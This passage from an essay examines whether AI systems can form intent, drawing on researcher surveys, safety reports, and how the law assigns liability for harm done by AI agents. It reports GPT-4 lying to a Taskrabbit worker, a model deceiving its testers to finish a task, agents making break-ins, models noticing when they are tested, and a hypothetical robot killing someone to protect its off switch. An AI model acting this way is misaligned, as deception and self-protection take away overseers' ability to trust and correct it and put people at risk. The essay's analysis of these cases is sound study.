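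In March 2025, the AAAI published the results of another presidential panel, whose members included Horvitz, Russell and Wooldridge (AAAI, 2025). In the panel's survey of 475 people, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. About 70% opposed halting research on artificial general intelligence until such systems could be fully controlled. By contrast, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

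The questions differ, and a person could consistently oppose a halt and favour a slowdown, so the answers don't show that opinion reversed in twenty months. A researcher could also want a slowdown because of worries about cyberattacks or biological weapons, while thinking that machine intent is a silly idea. Forecasts of how many people AI will harm also don't show whether any machine will have meant to harm them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, surveyed forecasters between May and June 2026 on the chances of various harms under different scenarios of AI progress.

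### Are the abilities still missing?

In 2016 there was good reason to put off the question. The AI100 panel observed that every AI system was specialised for particular tasks, and that each application took years of focused research. A machine built that way could not plan to kill Ann, and neither could AlphaZero.

This reason mostly no longer applies to software. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% by April 2026. Their success rate on cybersecurity problems rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%. Robots still fail at most household chores, and agents remain unreliable at keeping track of one person for weeks. So calling it premature to worry about a robot stalking Ann through a city is still reasonable if the doubt is about the robot's physical abilities, but much less so if it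 is about software's ability to plan the stalking.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is a government-backed assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with contributions from 100 experts, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. It concluded that current AI systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", in which systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. That might seem to support waiting, but it also found that systems were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was.

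That conclusion is about something much harder than killing one person. To escape human control permanently, a system would have to withstand everything governments and companies did to stop it. A robot that killed Ann on Tuesday morning could be seized by the police that afternoon, and it would still have intended to kill her. A system far too weak to threaten humanity could therefore still form an intent to kill one person.

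Bengio thought the most consequential change of the preceding year was the rise of agents that plan and act with internet access and credentials such as passwords. A person using a chatbot sees each answer before anything happens, whereas an agent may work for hours or days. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, he said greater autonomy "means less oversight". Autonomy in this sense is how long an agent works without anyone watching. An agent could have a lot of it without having goals of its own, but any harmful plan it did form would have more time to develop before someone noticed.

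### Is the motive missing?

Sceptics have a stronger case here. In April 2026 Quanta Magazine's essay on frightening AI stories concluded that current systems show no evidence of having developed their own goals, desires or will to survive. Anthropic's review of its models' break-ins that September found no such goals either. An agent's goal is also not usually "self-sustaining", the word used in the panel's 2016 statement, since it comes from a prompt and survives from one session to the next because a file preserves it. Nobody has yet documented a machine with a lasting wish of its own to hurt someone, so on a strict reading the panel's finding is still true.

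But an intention doesn't need a self-sustaining goal behind it. Mythos 5 intended its deception only as a means to finish a task its testers had set. A robot that killed Ann to protect its off switch would likewise intend her death, even if it had no further goal involving her once the parcel arrived. The 2016 statement joined long-term goals and intent in one phrase, which made it easy to assume that a machine without long-term goals could not have intent.

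Melanie Mitchell, one of the sceptics in the Quanta essay, worries that people trust AI with things they shouldn't. She warned that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role. She objects to the explanation that the system wants something. On her view, research into the system's behaviour would be overdue, even though it would be premature to investigate its desires.

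This is a reasonable way to set priorities, though the two investigations overlap. Whether an agent will attack again depends partly on what it was trying to achieve. But the International AI Safety Report warns that testing models before release is becoming harder because models are increasingly aware that researchers are studying them. This awareness isn't itself evidence of bad motives, since a harmless model might also notice that it was being tested.

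### Too vague to study?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told a story about GPT-4. The model couldn't solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out machines, so it went to Taskrabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. A worker there asked whether he was talking to a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Harari concluded that AI could already manipulate people.

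The transcripts of the experiment are evidence against much of this. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human, and had given it a Taskrabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They exchanged messages with the worker on the model's behalf. When it lost track of the task, they reminded it that it couldn't solve the puzzles and that the worker could. The model came up with the excuse about poor eyesight itself. OpenAI's published account of GPT-4 left out the prompts and the help. The Quanta essay suggests that such stories are excellent advertising because they make a product seem powerful.

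In "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argued that research on whether AI systems scheme was repeating the mistakes of psychologists who tried to teach apes sign language in the 1970s. The signing of the best-known ape, a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, looked impressive until Herbert Terrace, the psychologist who ran the project, studied the videotapes and found that Nim was largely responding to cues from his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues complained that researchers on scheming also relied too much on anecdotes, read human traits into what they saw, and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for. The reminders that testers gave GPT-4 are a good example.

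They called for better research, with stated hypotheses and proper controls. Several of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, where the Mythos 5 incident happened a year later. The institute's investigation of that incident came much closer to this standard. Investigators varied what they told the model about the maintainer and compared the effect with that of an explicit prohibition. They could do this without agreeing on a definition of desire or taking a view about consciousness.

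Vagueness is therefore a good reason to ask narrower questions, but not to wait. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner published their definition of intention in 2018, and it took Ward and colleagues six years to find the case of the sleeping viewer and repair the definition. Even the repaired version is hard to apply to a language model. If researchers had started only after a robot killed someone, a court might have waited years for a usable test or relied on a bad one.

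Some parts of the subject may be too vague for now. Anyone who insists that intent requires felt experience will have no way to test whether a machine has it. Probabilities of future catastrophe are also hard to interpret without past cases to base them on. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discussed, and preferred policies that would make society more resilient whichever way AI developed. Research into what a particular agent was doing when it harmed a particular person avoids most of this difficulty, because the harm has already happened.

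### The human guilty mind

David Stork, who edited the book in which Dennett's essay on HAL first appeared, introduced the essay again in 2020. He predicted that for quite some time the most relevant *mens rea* would belong to "some power-hungry human villain using AI", not to an evil machine, but he added, "but who knows?" He thought the most pressing dangers would come from deliberate misuse.

So far he has been right. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026) recounts press reports, citing American officials, that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance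 on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one.

None of these explanations attributes an aim to the software. Investigators need to establish who chose the target, what they knew about the school, and why they trusted their information. Critics who call machine intent a distraction fear that if reporters focused on whether Claude had wanted the children dead, the people who could answer those questions would face less scrutiny.

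Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms in three experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025). Participants read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of present harms, or as beneficial. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments measured opinions, not where governments spend money or what newspapers investigate, so the critics could still be right about those. But the results count against the simple version of their claim, that people have only so much concern and one worry drives out another.

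Stork's remark concerns which guilty mind will matter most, and for how long. It also leaves room for a few researchers to study whether a robot could form its own intent, even if most work on more pressing questions.

### Who answers for the agent?

A stronger sceptical argument than distraction is that talk of machine intent can give the people responsible an excuse. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. One of them, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, said manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves of responsibility for their machines.

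Air Canada tried something like this after its chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a discount once he had travelled. When he claimed the money, the airline denied liability for the chatbot's advice. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay. Kneer and Stuart's experiments suggest that a jury might be more receptive to such an argument, since people judged a company less reckless when its robot was more sophisticated.

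Lawmakers can remove this excuse without settling whether machines have intentions. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still argue that the harm was not foreseeable. Hu similarly thought that convicting a robot of a crime should not absolve its manufacturer, trainer or owner. She also pointed out that sometimes no human is sufficiently at fault for what a robot has done.

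That possibility is the best reason to ask about machine intent early. Suppose a delivery robot kills Ann to stop her from reaching its switch. Nobody ordered this, so no human has the purpose that murder usually requires. Whether anyone is guilty of a lesser crime depends on what they knew. If the developer's tests showed that the robot treated people at the switch as obstacles, selling it anyway looks like recklessness. If the robot failed to see Ann, the developer's knowledge of its plans is irrelevant, and the court would ask about the robot's cameras and brakes. The court therefore has to find out what the robot was doing before it can decide which human failure to look for.

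The law has long treated animals in this way. Under an old common-law rule, the owner of a dog that bit someone was liable if he knew that the dog was inclined to bite. Evidence about the dog's disposition counted against the owner without making the dog a defendant. Evidence about a machine's aims could likewise count against its developer, if courts treat it as something the developer should have acted on.

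This rule would be weaker for robots than for dogs, because a developer could avoid learning about a robot's plans by not testing for them, while an owner can hardly avoid noticing that his dog snaps at visitors. Courts and legislators would therefore have to decide what a careful developer should test for, and they cannot do that until somebody works out which tests are worth running.
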